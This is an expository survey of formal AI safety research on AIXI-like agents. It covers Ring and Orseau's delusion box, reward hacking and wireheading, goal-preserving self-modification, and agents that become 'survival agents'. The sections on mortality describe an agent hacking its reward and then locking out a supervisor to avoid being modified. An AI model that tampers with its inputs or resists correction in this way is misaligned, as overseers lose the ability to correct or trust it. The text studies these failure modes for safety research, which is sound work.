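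Good initial goals would not reliably prevent this. Designers could try many goals, Hutter writes, "but ultimately we will lose control", because the machines will build further machines. Machines that seek resources will gain more of them and spread, until most machines seek resources. They will limit their hostility toward each other only when peace benefits them, as modern states often prefer trade to war. Hutter expects the survivors to come as close to AIXI as their computers allow, so questions about AIXI would also be questions about future society.

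Hutter lists several questions about how AIXI would behave and answers them briefly. AIXI would probably trust a teacher, and would probably manipulate or threaten teachers to get more reward. It would probably not hack its reward system, because that would lead to death. He cites Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper on self-deceiving agents as work on such questions, but does not discuss how it affects his answer about reward hacking. He also asks whether pure reward maximizers are "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or would turn out friendly, but does not answer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) take a less relaxed view, reviewing the arguments that AIXI "would seek arbitrary power, including over us".

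Hutter expected a more immediate effect to be that people would value life less. Copying a software mind takes only the memory to store it and the computing power to run it. Someone with a backup from yesterday could take up a deadly sport and risk losing only a day of their life. Hutter expected governments to stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him could do the same research almost for free. He argued that people value life partly because it is expensive to replace, so they will value it less when replacing it is easy. It might then be ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or even kill AIs that have backups.

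The last step does not follow, because how easily a mind can be replaced affects how others treat it but does not settle how they should. Hutter also expected that, if virtual lives became easy to replace, the social drives that rest on valuing individual lives would eventually vanish. That would be worst for biological people, who have no backups, but he does not discuss them separately.

He also did not estimate how likely any of these harms were or suggest how to prevent them. He said that he considered only which futures are plausible, not which are desirable, because desirability is subjective and people may have little influence over the outcome. He listed friendly AI among the things one might want to preserve, along with diversity and the survival of at least one conscious species. He thought that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be people's reluctance to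 build such machines, but he did not think this very likely. He compared the difficulty of resisting the technology with the slow progress on climate change.

### Legg's case for starting early

Legg had treated the danger as a reason to act four years earlier. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, he argued only that nobody could rule out such a machine being built, and that the consequences would be so large that even a small probability justified preparing.

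Much of Legg's evidence concerned hardware. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. A wire on a microchip was about 20 times thinner than a nerve fiber and carried signals 4 million times faster. By a crude estimate, the brain performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, while the fastest computer of 2008 performed 10¹⁵. If that estimate was 100 times too low, Legg thought, a powerful enough machine was about ten years away, though he did not claim that anyone would know how to program it.

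Legg considered three ways of finding the program: scaling AIXI down, copying the brain's neocortex, and artificial evolution. For evolution, he suggested selecting candidates by the universal intelligence measure, beginning with trivial problems and adding harder ones. This process would favor machines that were good at getting reward, whatever the reward stood for. Legg worried that the measure might not work well enough to guide evolution, but he did not mention this side effect.

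The thesis ends with three pages on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. Legg expected that soon after the first convincing demonstration, someone would build a much larger and more powerful machine. He thought this could bring "unprecedented wealth" or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He argued that people could not wait until such machines seemed close to consider the ethics, because ethics develops more slowly than technology. His example was gender and racial equality, which people debated for centuries and many still do not accept.

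Legg also wanted to use the theory itself to study the safety of intelligent machines. He noted that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the Singularity Institute, was examining whether AIXI could help with this. He hoped that his own introduction to AIXI, written for readers who found Hutter's mathematics hard, would draw more people into such work. He called the institute perhaps the leading organization in the field, and said that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

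Legg sums up the danger in the phrase "power amplifies intention". The phrase fits a machine that pursues what its builders intended, and it makes the outcome depend on how well they prepare. But Hutter's 2005 paragraph describes a machine that seeks only reward and might threaten its builders to get it. Their good intentions do not protect them unless they can put those intentions into the machine. The closing pages of Legg's thesis do not mention this problem, even though the thesis is about AIXI.

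The thesis also gives neither a probability of disaster nor a date. On 31 December 2011 Legg posted a forecast for human-level artificial general intelligence, leaving his earlier prediction unchanged. His forecast was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates. Its mean was 2028 and its most likely year was 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself. On this forecast, about 17 years remained for the ethical debate he had called for in 2008. DeepMind, the company he co-founded, later sold itself to Google for $400 million on condition that Google promise to set up an AI ethics board, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers.

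## Why would a reward-seeking agent choose to deceive its own senses?

Hutter expected AIXI to leave its reward system alone, much as most people avoid hard drugs, but he did not calculate what AIXI would gain by tampering with it. Ring and Orseau did the calculation in 2011 for AIXI and three other kinds of universal agent, and concluded that AIXI would tamper. They presented their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" and gave proofs only where they could.

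One of Ring and Orseau's examples is a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that it can do both perfectly by turning in circles. It still has to move about in the real world to get its reward, however pointlessly. Ring and Orseau wanted to know what a cleverer agent would do if it could also change its own sensor readings.

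### A box between the world and the agent

In Hutter's model, the agent receives the environment's observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which the agent is supposed to act on, and a delusion box, which every observation from the inner environment passes through before reaching the agent.

The box runs a program *d*, which takes the observation *oᵉ* that the inner environment sent and produces the observation *o* that the agent receives. The agent writes this program. Each of its actions therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action *aᵉ* for the inner environment:

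```
a = (d, aᵉ)
o = d(oᵉ)
```

At first, *d* passes everything through unchanged. Suppose a cleaning robot observes a camera picture and a reward between 0 and 1. It could rewrite *d* to leave the picture alone and replace the reward with 1, or to always show a clean floor.

The box stands for any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward or taping a photograph over the camera. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment cannot read *d*, so no supervisor can detect the tampering and respond. This makes tampering less risky for the agent than it would usually be.

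Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, calls this kind of tampering "indirect wireheading" and counts television, novels and video games as delusion boxes that people use. He warns against confusing it with "AI boxing", which means confining a dangerous AI. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, thought the comparison with Olds and Milner's rats was exact only for agents that receive a reward signal, because those agents, like the rats, can act to raise their reward directly. For agents without a reward signal, he considered the delusion box a natural extension of wireheading.

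### Four agents

Ring and Orseau's four agents all choose actions by the same three-line recursion. They differ only in their utility functions and their horizon functions, which set the weight given to each future step.

| Agent | Utility | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | 1 for the next *m* steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step into the future |
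| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next *m* steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history | 1 exactly *m* steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the universal prior. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, so it tries to reach it quickly. The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility whenever its observations contradict a program that might have been the environment, because that program's weight drops out of ρ(*h*). Its utility lies between −1 and 0, while the general definition requires a number between 0 and 1, but adding 1 would fix this without changing its choices.

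Ring and Orseau also define a version of each agent that already knows the true environment. They expect each learning agent to end up behaving like that version, but they do not prove it.

### The reward-seeker's calculation

Ring and Orseau argue in their Statement 1 that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence (P(DB) in their notation), and let *r* be the average reward per step it expects without using the box. If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not.

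```
value of using the box      is at least  P · 1
value of not using the box  is at most   P · r + (1 − P) · 1  =  1 − P(1 − r)

P > 1 − P(1 − r)    when    P(2 − r) > 1,    that is,    P > 1/(2 − r)
```

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step by honest work therefore uses the box by the time *P* passes 1/1.5, or 0.67. One that earns 0.9 uses it by the time *P* passes 1/1.1, or 0.91. The threshold rises with the reward from honest work, but it reaches 1 only if that work earns the maximum reward.

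The agent may switch earlier than this because the calculation favors honest work, assuming that it earns perfect reward in every world without a box and that trying to program a missing box earns nothing. If honest work earns *r* whether or not the box exists, the agent switches as soon as *P* exceeds *r*. This lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5 for the agent earning 0.5, and barely changes it for the agent earning 0.9.

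An agent that plans ahead can also try the box once to see what happens. Suppose it plans over ten steps, earns 0.5 per step by honest work, and loses one step's reward if it tries a box that does not exist. Honest work earns 5 in total. Trying the box earns 10 if it exists and 4.5 if it does not, so the agent tries it if the probability *P* that the box exists is above about 0.09.

The agent uses the delusion box because its utility is the reward it receives, and a 1 from the box counts as much as a 1 from the inner environment. It is not mistaken about anything when it does this. Its program replaces the reward but lets the camera picture through, so the cleaning robot still sees that the floor is dirty. Ring and Orseau compare the agent with a human drug user, but point out that it keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

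Once the agent is certain of the box, all its ordinary actions bring a reward of 1 and are therefore worth the same. Ring and Orseau break ties in alphabetical order, so what the robot did to the floor would depend on which action came first in the list. They assume here that nothing can harm the agent, so Hutter's comparison with drugs doesn't apply. When the environment can alter the agent's code, the agent has something to lose, and it comes to act like an agent whose only goal is survival.

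They add in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this. By that machine's own measure, using the box is an improvement.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter, presents small versions of AIXI and its relatives that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent searches a grid for a square that dispenses reward. Another square alters the agent so that everything it observes afterwards carries the maximum reward. The agent searched normally until that square came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight to it and did nothing useful again. This confirms the arithmetic of Statement 1. But the agent could evidently already predict what the square would do, and the weak point of the argument is whether an agent would learn this.

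### Would the agent ever find the box?

Ring and Orseau's agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but they assume it has "already explored its environment" enough for *P* to be as high as the argument needs. Hibbard restated the argument in 2012 and wrote that exploration can push *P* arbitrarily close to 1. He also noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments for the first three statements, though written formally, were not complete proofs.

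A reward-seeking agent may not explore that much. Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early, a result that Aslanides restates. In some environments, from some step onward, AIXI's expected reward stays half a point below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI stops exploring because it expects more reward from continuing its current behavior. An AIXI earning 0.9 per step by honest work might stop exploring before it learned about the box.

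The agent's prior can also keep it away from the box. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy that earns more than some small amount of reward, there is a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to that policy. Ignoring the box is such a policy if the agent can earn reward without it. Statement 1 therefore holds for an AIXI that has come to believe in the box, but not for every AIXI.

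But fixing the exploration problem brings the delusion problem back. Tor Lattimore, who worked with Hutter, designed an agent called BayesExp, which behaves like AIXI most of the time and explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. According to a theorem that Aslanides quotes, BayesExp's performance eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. In a world with a delusion box, that agent would use the box and collect a reward of 1 at every step. BayesExp must therefore end up using the box nearly all the time, unless it first falls into a trap from which no policy could recover.

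### Faking a goal and faking a prediction

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will also use the box. Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations alone, so the agent reaches its goal when it receives the right observations, whatever has happened in the world. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup from another room, which takes ten actions, and it reaches its goal when its camera has shown the cup in its gripper for three steps in a row. The box can supply those three pictures immediately.

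The horizon function halves the value of the goal with each step of delay:

```
value of faking         is at least  P · 2⁻³   =  P · 0.125
value of honest work    is at most   2⁻¹⁰      =  0.00098

the robot fakes when    P > 2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻³  =  2⁻⁷  ≈  0.008
```

A robot that thinks there is a 1% chance that a box exists that would let it deceive its own senses will try it, because the expected value is 0.01 × 0.125 = 0.00125, more than it can get by working without deception.

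The threshold is low almost entirely because the robot is impatient. If the goal lost only 1 percent of its value per step, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or 0.93, and the robot would have to be nearly certain of the box. If faking the observations took as many steps as honest work, the threshold would be 1. The robot would then have a reason to choose the box only because honest work might fail, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

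Statement 3 is that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box, because it can predict its own program better than it can predict the world. Each wrong prediction rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent needs about −log₂ w mistakes to identify a program of weight w. Suppose the worlds containing a box have a combined weight of 1/16 and the true world has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent needs about 4 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, and about 100 to learn which world it is in.

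The prediction-seeking agent programs the delusion box once worlds with a box hold more than half of its remaining probability weight. It can make the box output endless zeros, for example, and then predict zeros. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace the whole observation, not just a reward, so they blind themselves. Ring and Orseau thought this was closer to what happens to human drug users.

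Yampolskiy describes a real program, Eurisko, that failed in a similar way without a delusion box. Douglas Lenat designed it in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules and goals. He would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

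### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Suppose eight programs could be the environment, each with weight 1/8, and six contain a delusion box. The agent programs the box to output zeros, and it receives zeros. If the two programs without a box predicted something else, they drop out, the total weight of the remaining programs, ρ(*h*), falls from 1 to 6/8, and the agent has learned that the box exists. If it uses the box again, all six remaining programs predict zeros, so none drops out and it learns nothing. If it instead opens a door in the inner environment, and three programs predict a corridor and three a cupboard, three drop out and ρ(*h*) falls to 3/8. The agent therefore has no reason to keep using the box.

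Ring and Orseau argued this only for the twin that already knows the true environment, and said they expected the learning agent to behave similarly. The argument is easy to extend to the learning agent for most of its life. The box turns each inner observation into a single observation, and may turn two different ones into the same one. So whatever the agent could rule out after seeing the altered observation, it could also have ruled out after seeing the original. Once every program consistent with the agent's observations contains a box, altering the observations can therefore reduce what the agent learns but never increase it, as long as the inner environment does not react to the box.

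Orseau gave a shorter explanation in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He said that an agent can easily fake rewards, but it cannot add new knowledge to the environment, because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

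The explanation assumes an agent with unlimited computing power, which knows at once what any program it writes will output. A real machine has limited computing power, so it could program the box to show it digits of π that it had never calculated, and each digit would surprise it. If the machine counted surprise as knowledge, it could do this forever without learning anything about its surroundings.

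### The detuned television

Orseau developed the knowledge-seeking agent further without Ring. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes it as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" because, like AIXI, it acts on the world, but its only goal is to learn. Orseau did not consider AIXI fully autonomous because it needs a teacher to define its tasks through rewards. He proved that, for a class of horizon functions, the knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), adds that a definition of general intelligence that depends on a teacher is arguably incomplete.

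The 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. Orseau told MIRI that in a world with randomness, the agent may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He added that one could well call this self-delusion, although the agent hasn't touched its inputs.

The agent makes this mistake because it measures knowledge by how improbable it thought its observations were. Suppose it can either watch a television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely random patterns, or run an experiment with two possible outcomes that will settle which of two equally likely programs is the true environment. The table scores both options by surprise and by information gain. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave the observation. Information gain is how much the agent's uncertainty about which program is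 true goes down.

| | Watch the television | Run the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Watching the television yields no information, because both programs predict random patterns and neither can be ruled out. An entropy-seeking agent, which scores by surprise, watches it anyway. The 2011 agent's formula uses the probability instead of its logarithm, but it ranks the options in the same order. In a deterministic world, each program either predicts an observation with certainty or rules it out, so the agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which program is correct, and scoring by surprise is equivalent to scoring by information gained. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this equivalence and the failure in random worlds.

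Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, switched to information gain. They call the new agent KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They show that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the consequences of its actual behavior. KL-KSA also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Orseau expected it to move between sources of information instead of fixing on one.

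Aslanides tested entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in a small grid with a source of noise. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent fixated on the noise and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In a separate run without the noise, the information-seeking agent had visited every reachable square well before step 200 and was still looking for more to learn.

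Rewarding an agent for surprise can also fail without any noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two possible environments and only one action that tells them apart. An entropy-seeking agent may not take that action if the probabilities of the possible observations add up to less than 1. This happens under the universal prior because some programs stop producing output.

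### Safe for people, or useful to them?

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence" because it behaves as its designers specified, continuing to investigate the real world instead of deceiving itself. This reliability does not make the agent safe, because neither −ρ(*h*) nor information gain refers to people.

A knowledge-seeker that can already predict what a town will do if left alone learns nothing by watching it, but it might learn a lot by cutting off the water supply. People are complicated, so the agent would have some reason to keep them alive, but only as long as it could learn more by studying them than by doing something else with them. Avoiding traps doesn't protect them either, because for the 2013 agent a trap is a situation where it can learn nothing more. A disaster that killed everyone but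 left the agent plenty to investigate would not be a trap.

Exploring is dangerous in itself. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a short summary of a paper written with Hutter, reports that an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong long-run performance will also explore enough to kill itself, if its environment is even minimally difficult and dangerous. Its advice on safe exploration is "Don't do it", and it recommends leaving exploration to a trusted person instead. The result concerns the agent's own survival, but people nearby would be exposed to the same experiments.

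Hibbard objected instead that the knowledge-seeker's utility and horizon functions were too specialized. He wanted a way to prevent self-delusion that would work for the many different agents people might design. A knowledge-seeker's designers cannot ask it to clean a floor or win a game. Orseau saw this as an advantage because the agent needs no teacher, but it makes the agent unsuitable for people who want a particular job done.

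A knowledge-seeker may still do useful things by accident. In one of Aslanides' gridworlds, the entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than the small version of AIXI, although they were not seeking it. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. To make the agent useful on purpose, its designers would have to add a term to its utility function, such as one for clean floors. If the agent calculated that term from its observations, it could increase its utility by programming the delusion box to show a clean floor. Hibbard proposed calculating the term from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

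## What happens when an agent can rewrite itself, or be rewritten?

Hibbard's remedy for self-delusion, like any other careful choice of utility function, works only while the agent keeps the function its designers gave it. An agent that can edit its own program could replace that function with one that always returns 1. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) also treat it as self-modification when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, or when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, because both events change how the machine will act from then on. They do not count learning, because a learning agent follows one fixed rule that turns histories into actions, and acts differently later only because its history is longer.

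### Why an agent might leave its goals alone

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code, including its utility function, but only after it proves that the rewrite will bring strictly more expected utility according to its current utility function. For example, if the machine gets utility for each parcel it sorts correctly, it will install a faster routine once it proves that the routine will sort more parcels. Changing its utility function to always return 1 would not sort more parcels, so it cannot prove that this change helps, and it keeps its goal. Schmidhuber concluded, in a passage that Hibbard quotes, that the machine will change its utility function only if the change is provably "useful according to the present utility function". The proof requirement also makes the machine pass up every helpful rewrite that it cannot prove to be helpful.

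The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached a similar conclusion without mathematics in a 2008 paper on the basic drives he expected in any sufficiently intelligent system. One is a drive to preserve its own goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also work towards it, so it has a reason to keep the goal and to stop other agents from corrupting it. Similarly, a parent would refuse a pill that made them perfectly content but removed all their love for their children.

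Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent can foresee what its altered self would do and judges that behavior by its current goal. It also assumes that nothing in the environment rewards the agent for becoming a different kind of machine.

### The simpleton gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) gave agents patterned on AIXI the power to change their own code, which the environment could read but not alter. They introduced the "simpleton gambit" to examine whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. In this gambit, the agent can get very high utility by turning itself into a trivial program that takes the same default action forever.

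Because the environment can read the agent's code, it can reserve the reward for a real simpleton. If it could observe only actions, an intelligent agent could collect the reward by choosing the default action at every step, and stop as soon as something better came along.

According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, an agent that maximizes utility accepts the offer to become a simpleton because it could not earn as much in any other way. But if the agent is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little, since it can no longer act. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent plans over ten steps and earns 0.5 per step by honest work. As a simpleton, it would earn 1 per step if the offer is genuine and 0 if it is not. Honest work brings 5 in total, and accepting brings 10 × *P* on average, where *P* is the probability that the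 offer is genuine. The agent therefore accepts once *P* passes 0.5. The same agent would try the delusion box at a probability of about 0.09, because it could return to honest work after one wasted step, which a simpleton cannot do.

The definitions of the four agents in the previous section determine which offers each would accept, so an offer that tempts one may be worthless to another.

| Agent | Accepts if the simpleton would receive | Reason |
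|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | More reward than the agent could earn itself | Reward counts the same whichever program chose the action |
| Goal-seeking | The observations that meet its goal, sooner than the agent could get them | It can reach its goal only once, so it has no later use for its intelligence |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations with an obvious pattern, such as endless zeros | Its utility depends only on whether the predictions are right |
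| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out more programs than the agent's own experiments would | Nothing else has any value for it |

The prediction-seeking agent agrees to become a simpleton only if its predictions still count afterward. Ring and Orseau assume they do in the companion paper, where they add up the errors that follow the change. The predictions come from the prior inside the utility function, so a program that does nothing can still score perfectly.

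The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to tempt, because the environment has to offer it real information. But an environment could still tempt it with enough surprises. Suppose the agent's own experiments rule out a fifth of the remaining probability weight at each step, while a simpleton would see a stream of unpredictable bits that each rule out half. After ten steps, the experiments would leave about 11% of the weight and the stream about 0.1%, so an agent that looks ten steps ahead would choose to become the simpleton.

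All four agents would be correctly following their current utility functions in accepting. Omohundro's drive does not protect them, because each agent gains more utility by giving up its ability to pursue it. Orseau and Ring called agents that can lose this ability "mortal".

### When the environment can also write the code

In the companion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, where anything might damage it, and an infinitely fast device outside runs it. Each action now has three parts and each observation has two:

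```
a = (d, aᵉ, c′)
o = (o″, c)
```

The agent now outputs *c′*, the code it wants to run next, along with the box's program *d* and the ordinary action *aᵉ*. The environment returns an observation *o″* and the code *c* that will actually run, which can differ from *c′*.

In the recursion, the code *c* now makes the next choice, and the agent values the future according to what that code would do. An agent that foresees becoming a simpleton therefore takes into account the choices a simpleton would make.

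They add a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code, *c₀*. Its utility at each step is 1 if its code is identical to *c₀* and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps it learn how to avoid dangers, but it explores only as far as it expects to be safe.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 5 is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. They describe an environment where action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. Over ten steps, it expects a utility of 10 from action 1, which is the maximum, so action 0 can't do better and might lose the agent a step. Action 0 may later become harmless or even useful, but the agent will never find out.

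The survival agent would normally not use the delusion box, because faked observations contain no information about threats to its code. It would use the box only in an unusual environment that alters agents that don't.

### The reward-seeker that guards its box

Ring and Orseau argue for their main result about mortality, Statement 6, in a simplified case. The agent's program can only be the original or a simpleton that always takes action 0 and sets the delusion box to output 0. The agent can also fake its reward while still receiving everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, as ordinary information. Under these conditions, they say, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

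The argument compares the utilities of the two agents at each step. If the original program was running, it had set the box to output 1, because any lower reward would mean that it was not optimal. So an intact program implies a reward of 1. If the simpleton was running instead, the reward is 0, so a reward of 1 implies an intact program. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is unchanged, which is what the survival agent maximizes. (Ring and Orseau's reward depends on the code from one step earlier, while the survival agent counts the current code, so the match is with a survival agent that looks one step less far ahead.)

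In Hutter's comparison with hard drugs, catastrophe was supposed to deter an agent from hacking its reward. Ring and Orseau's agent hacks its reward anyway and then works to prevent the catastrophe.

The deluded agent can also put all its effort into preventing modification, because the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step whatever else it does. An agent doing honest work would lose reward while it did this. Suppose the deluded agent plans over 100 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a supervisor will turn it into a simpleton that gets no reward. Its expected total is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63. If it can lock the supervisor out, the total rises to 100.

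The exact match between the two agents depends on the simpleton being the only alternative program. If a supervisor instead installed a different program that also set the box to 1, the survival agent would lose everything because its code had changed, but the reinforcement-learning agent would lose nothing, because it protects its code only to keep the reward coming. Ring and Orseau say that the argument applies more generally and that real reward-seeking agents "can, under reasonable circumstances, behave precisely like survival agents". The simplified case supports this where most changes to the code would end the reward, which is likely if the changes are accidents or a supervisor's attempts to stop the agent.

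The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must replace its observations to fake its goal but may need real ones to stay safe long enough to do so. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe state first and then use the box, or to pursue the goal honestly. If honest pursuit is dangerous, it may prefer the box. They suggest it could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

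For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau assume a simpleton that passes the inner environment's observations through unchanged. An intact agent can predict its own box forever, while a simpleton faces a complicated world and gets many predictions wrong. The agent therefore protects its code much as a survival agent would. But it cannot see the outside world while it uses the box, and if it looks out for threats, it receives observations that it may fail to predict. They call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may well choose the box.

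Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If a modified agent sees only predictable zeros, this agent can be surprised only while its code is intact, so, like a survival agent, it has a reason to protect itself. But intact code does not guarantee surprise. An agent that was safe in an empty room would soon have nothing left to learn, and it would have to go out and take risks. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous" but that it still behaves as expected.

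### Hibbard's proof

Ring and Orseau offered arguments about agents that the environment could edit. Hibbard gave a proof for the easier case, in which the environment cannot edit the agent. He asked whether an agent whose utility function kept it from deluding itself might replace that function with one that allowed self-delusion.

Hibbard defined a self-modifying policy as a rule that takes the history and returns the next action and the policy to use after it. The value of a policy is its expected utility, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ, a constant between 0 and 1. The optimal policy, π\*, always returns the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. His Proposition 4 is that π\* always returns itself as the next policy.

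The proof assumes, for contradiction, that after some history π\* returns an action *a′* and a different policy π′ because this is worth strictly more than *a′* followed by π\*.

1. Both options begin with the same action, so the same observations can follow with the same probabilities. The option with π′ can be worth more on average only if π′ is worth strictly more than π\* after at least one of those observations.
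2. After that observation, the utility of the current step is the same for both policies, and so is the discount. Whatever advantage π′ has must come from the pair of action and policy it chooses next, which must be worth strictly more than the pair π\* would choose.
3. But π\* chooses the most valuable pair there is, and the pair that π′ chooses is one of those available. It cannot be worth more, so the supposition is false.

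Switching to another policy gains nothing, because π\* can already do anything useful that the other policy would do.

Hibbard's proof rests on three assumptions, and it would fail without one of them, the constant discount. Suppose an agent counts the utility of the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. At step 2 it will choose between X, which gives 0.5 immediately, and Y, which gives 1 at step 3. At step 1 the agent prefers X because it ignores step 3, but at step 2 it will prefer Y. At step 1 it therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will choose X. An agent with a constant discount of 0.9 prefers Y at both steps and has no such reason. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a constant discount, because the value of its goal halves with each step. Their other three agents do not, so the proof does not cover them.

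Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. This excludes the simpleton gambit, where the environment rewards a particular kind of code, and the edits that the survival agent guards against. Finally, he assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He took this assumption from the Gödel machine and defended it by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

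The proposition seems to imply that an agent would never improve its beliefs either. Hibbard answers that an agent improves its model of the world by looking back at its record, as the ordinary universal agent already does. It cannot evaluate a better model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to do so. He also expected that an agent might add computing power or better sensors to its physical machinery, which the framework does not describe. He warned that no proof can guarantee how a physical agent will behave, because it might make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

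### Which function does the judging?

Hutter returned to the question four years later in the 2016 paper he wrote with Everitt and two others. They found that an agent's drive to preserve its goals depends on two details of how it calculates the value of its future. The first is whether it scores future steps with its current utility function or with the one it will have by then. The second is whether it assumes that its present policy will choose its later actions or foresees that an altered policy will choose them.

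Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step by pursuing its goal. It can instead install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to work, so its old function would give it 0 per step and its new one would give it 1. With a discount of 0.9, a steady utility of *x* per step has a total value of 10*x*. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which calculate as follows:

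| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects future actions from | Keep the goal | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Either policy | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present policy | 8 | 8 | No preference |
| Realistic | Its present function | The policy it will have then | 8 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The three agents face the same facts and choose differently. The hedonistic agent judges the switch by how satisfied it will be afterward, and it will be perfectly satisfied. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting its utility to 1 is always optimal for such an agent. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it reset its utility function to return 1 by typing a certain command instead of a move. After that, its only concern is that someone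 might change the function back. In the worst case, it becomes a survival agent like the deluded reward-seeker, although it has altered its goal rather than its observations. They compare such agents to computer viruses, which are much simpler and already hard to stop. They add that in a milder case the agent might not care whether anyone shut it down.

The ignorant agent assigns 8 to both options because it assumes that it will keep pursuing its old goal even after the switch. If it switches, it gets 0. It could just as easily damage its own circuits, since it assigns the same value to a modification that ruins it as to one that does nothing. AIXI is an agent of this kind, because its recursion takes the best action at every later step, as if AIXI will still be there to choose it. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who ignore self-modification will probably build either a hedonistic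 or an ignorant agent.

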